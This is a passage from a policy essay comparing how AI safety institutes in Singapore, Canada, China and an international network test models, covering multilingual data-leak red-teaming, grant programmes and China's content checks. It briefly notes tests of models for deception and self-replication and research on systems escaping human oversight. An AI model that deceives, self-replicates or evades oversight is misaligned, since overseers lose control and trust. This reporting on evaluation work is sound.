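Much of Singapore AISI's published work concerns data leaks and how AI systems perform in different languages. In its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* (2026), participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI applications reveal private data in English and regional languages. The applications behaved inconsistently, and their protections were inadequate in several languages. In a joint study with South Korea, the institute tested whether AI agents could complete routine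 office work without leaking data. A broader report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), does discuss the growth of misuse, along with incidents and the risks of autonomous agents.

This research studies everyday harm with the techniques that other institutes use to study weapons risks. It also finds problems that a test in English would miss, which matters because a safeguard that works only in English would do little to protect a bank in Jakarta from a thief who writes in another language.

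Canada's AI Safety Institute sits in the industry department, even though Canada belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with Britain and the United States and its signals-intelligence agency works closely with GCHQ and the NSA. This makes Canada a harder case for the view that strong intelligence agencies produce security institutes. *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, published by the institute, lists impersonation and fraud among the risks the institute studies, along with systems that are dangerous or escape human oversight.

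Canada's institute has no regulatory authority, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. Much of its work is giving grants, and academics steer the research programme. The first ten projects got $100,000 each. iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* mentions a tool to detect foreign interference, a project to stop models memorising private information, and Yoshua Bengio's study of the hidden reasons behind models' decisions. The programme awarded $2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*).

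Canada also has its own AI developer, Cohere, which has signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. Cohere mostly sells to businesses and doesn't compete to build the most capable model, which may be one reason the government has felt less pressure to test for catastrophic risks.

### China checks content first

In China, the Cyberspace Administration, which polices online speech, is also the main regulator of chatbots. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The Chinese government therefore has a routine power to block launches, which British ministers lack and American officials have had to improvise.

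The regulator uses the power largely to control content. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that tells companies to test for 31 risks with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The risks range from inciting people to overthrow the state to discrimination, stolen trade secrets and breaches of privacy. The document also warns developers that people might use their models to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but weapons are not among the 31 risks.

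In China, research bodies do most of the published testing for frontier risks. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory reported in July 2025 on tests of Chinese and foreign models for help with hacking, biology and chemistry, and for signs of deception and self-replication. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and state think tanks, has presented itself since early 2025 as the counterpart of foreign institutes, but it can't block a model. Outsiders don't know whether the Chinese security services run their own tests.

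In China, "security" covers a chatbot's political statements as well as its knowledge of pathogens. The US government has taken a small step in that direction by having CAISI measure foreign political bias, but it does not require domestic chatbots to pass such a test before release.

### What became of the international network

The institutes that met in San Francisco in November 2024 called themselves the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Since a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and names Britain as coordinator. The United States led the network in its first year.

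The network's ten members are unchanged: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It connects governments that are already on good terms but leaves out China, the country whose open-weight models they most want to understand.

Joint tests began with ordinary subjects. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* reports that one exercise, led by Singapore and Japan, examined how well safeguards worked in different languages. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. The third exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, according to Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”*. The members were trying to build a common way of testing agents more than to rank models, so the exercise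 provides less evidence about danger than UK AISI's own cyber ranges do.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, getting the best performance from a model and recording what happened. In October, thirty researchers and engineers from the Japanese and South Korean institutes held a first joint technical workshop of their own, where the Korean side presented its work on attacking models that handle images as well as text (春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*).

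The public record doesn't show that the turn to national security in London and Washington has reduced what the network's members share. The United States still takes part, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* sets out the practices members have agreed on for automated tests. Two of the three subjects in the agent exercise were everyday harms. The network's joint exercises haven't covered biological or chemical weapons, but they didn't before the renamings either.

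Canada's institute has written the clearest account of what to publish about a test and what to withhold. It argues for as much openness as possible about the test's purpose and method, but would withhold datasets on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, as well as details of jailbreaks. Although the institute has a broad civilian remit, this is roughly the rule a security institute would choose.

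The more serious obstacle is access to models, which the network can't supply. Even with an excellent method, a Kenyan or Australian tester needs a developer's permission to test a model before its release, and the American rules may not allow developers to share an unreleased model with a foreign government. Britain and the United States have done their most sensitive joint work outside the network, including the tests that led Anthropic to rebuild its safeguards.

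### Technology or institutions?

The technology itself may force governments to set up a security track, because a model that can break into a company network worries any government that tests it. Alternatively, such tracks may grow where there are already powerful intelligence agencies and leading AI companies. The table's intelligence column is a rough judgement, and the table leaves out the EU, which has no general responsibility for national security.

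| | Foreign intelligence | AI developers at home | Where testing has ended up |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Very large | Several leaders | National-security tests, some classified, outside the regulators |
| Britain | Large for its size | Google DeepMind, under American ownership | Mainly security, with some work on crime and loss of control |
| France | Large for its size | Mistral | An institute that the defence and security secretariat helps to steer |
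| Canada | Substantial | Cohere | A broad research institute in the industry department |
| Japan | Smaller | None near the frontier | A broad institute that is adding security tests |
| Singapore | Small | None near the frontier | A university institute working on leaks, languages and agents |
| China | Very large | Several near the frontier | Compulsory content checks, with separate research on frontier risks |

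Governments worry about similar risks because they are responding to the same technology. The European law, the Japanese plan and the Chinese guidance each mention weapons or cyberattacks, though these governments have little else in common. Japan is the best evidence, because it changed its plan within months of AI models becoming much better at hacking, and it had no frontier AI company of its own to protect or promote.

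The news about Mythos doesn't explain the separation, because Japan had the same news as Britain and gave the extra work to a broad institute. To run classified tests under a chain of command that ends with an intelligence agency, a government needs both an agency with the expertise and developers it can get to cooperate. The United States has both. France also fits this pattern, since its defence and security secretariat, which reports to the prime minister, helps run its institute.

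But Canada and China only partly fit this pattern. Canada has the intelligence ties but kept a civilian research body. China has the agencies and the companies, but it joined content and security in one system because its leaders regard political speech as a security matter. Strong agencies and companies seem to make a separate track possible but not inevitable. The outcome also depends on what a government counts as a threat to the state.

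Seven countries are too few to settle this, and their choices aren't independent. Britain's summit prompted several of the institutes, the United States convened the network, and they all test much the same American and Chinese models. One new case could change the balance, and Japan may provide it, since its plan asks for more technical staff and a better place to run evaluations. If those evaluations become secret and the institute drops its guides for hospitals and robot makers, the technology will look like the stronger cause. If the same 12 ministries are still sharing the results in a few years, the British and American pattern will look more like a result of those two countries' own institutions.
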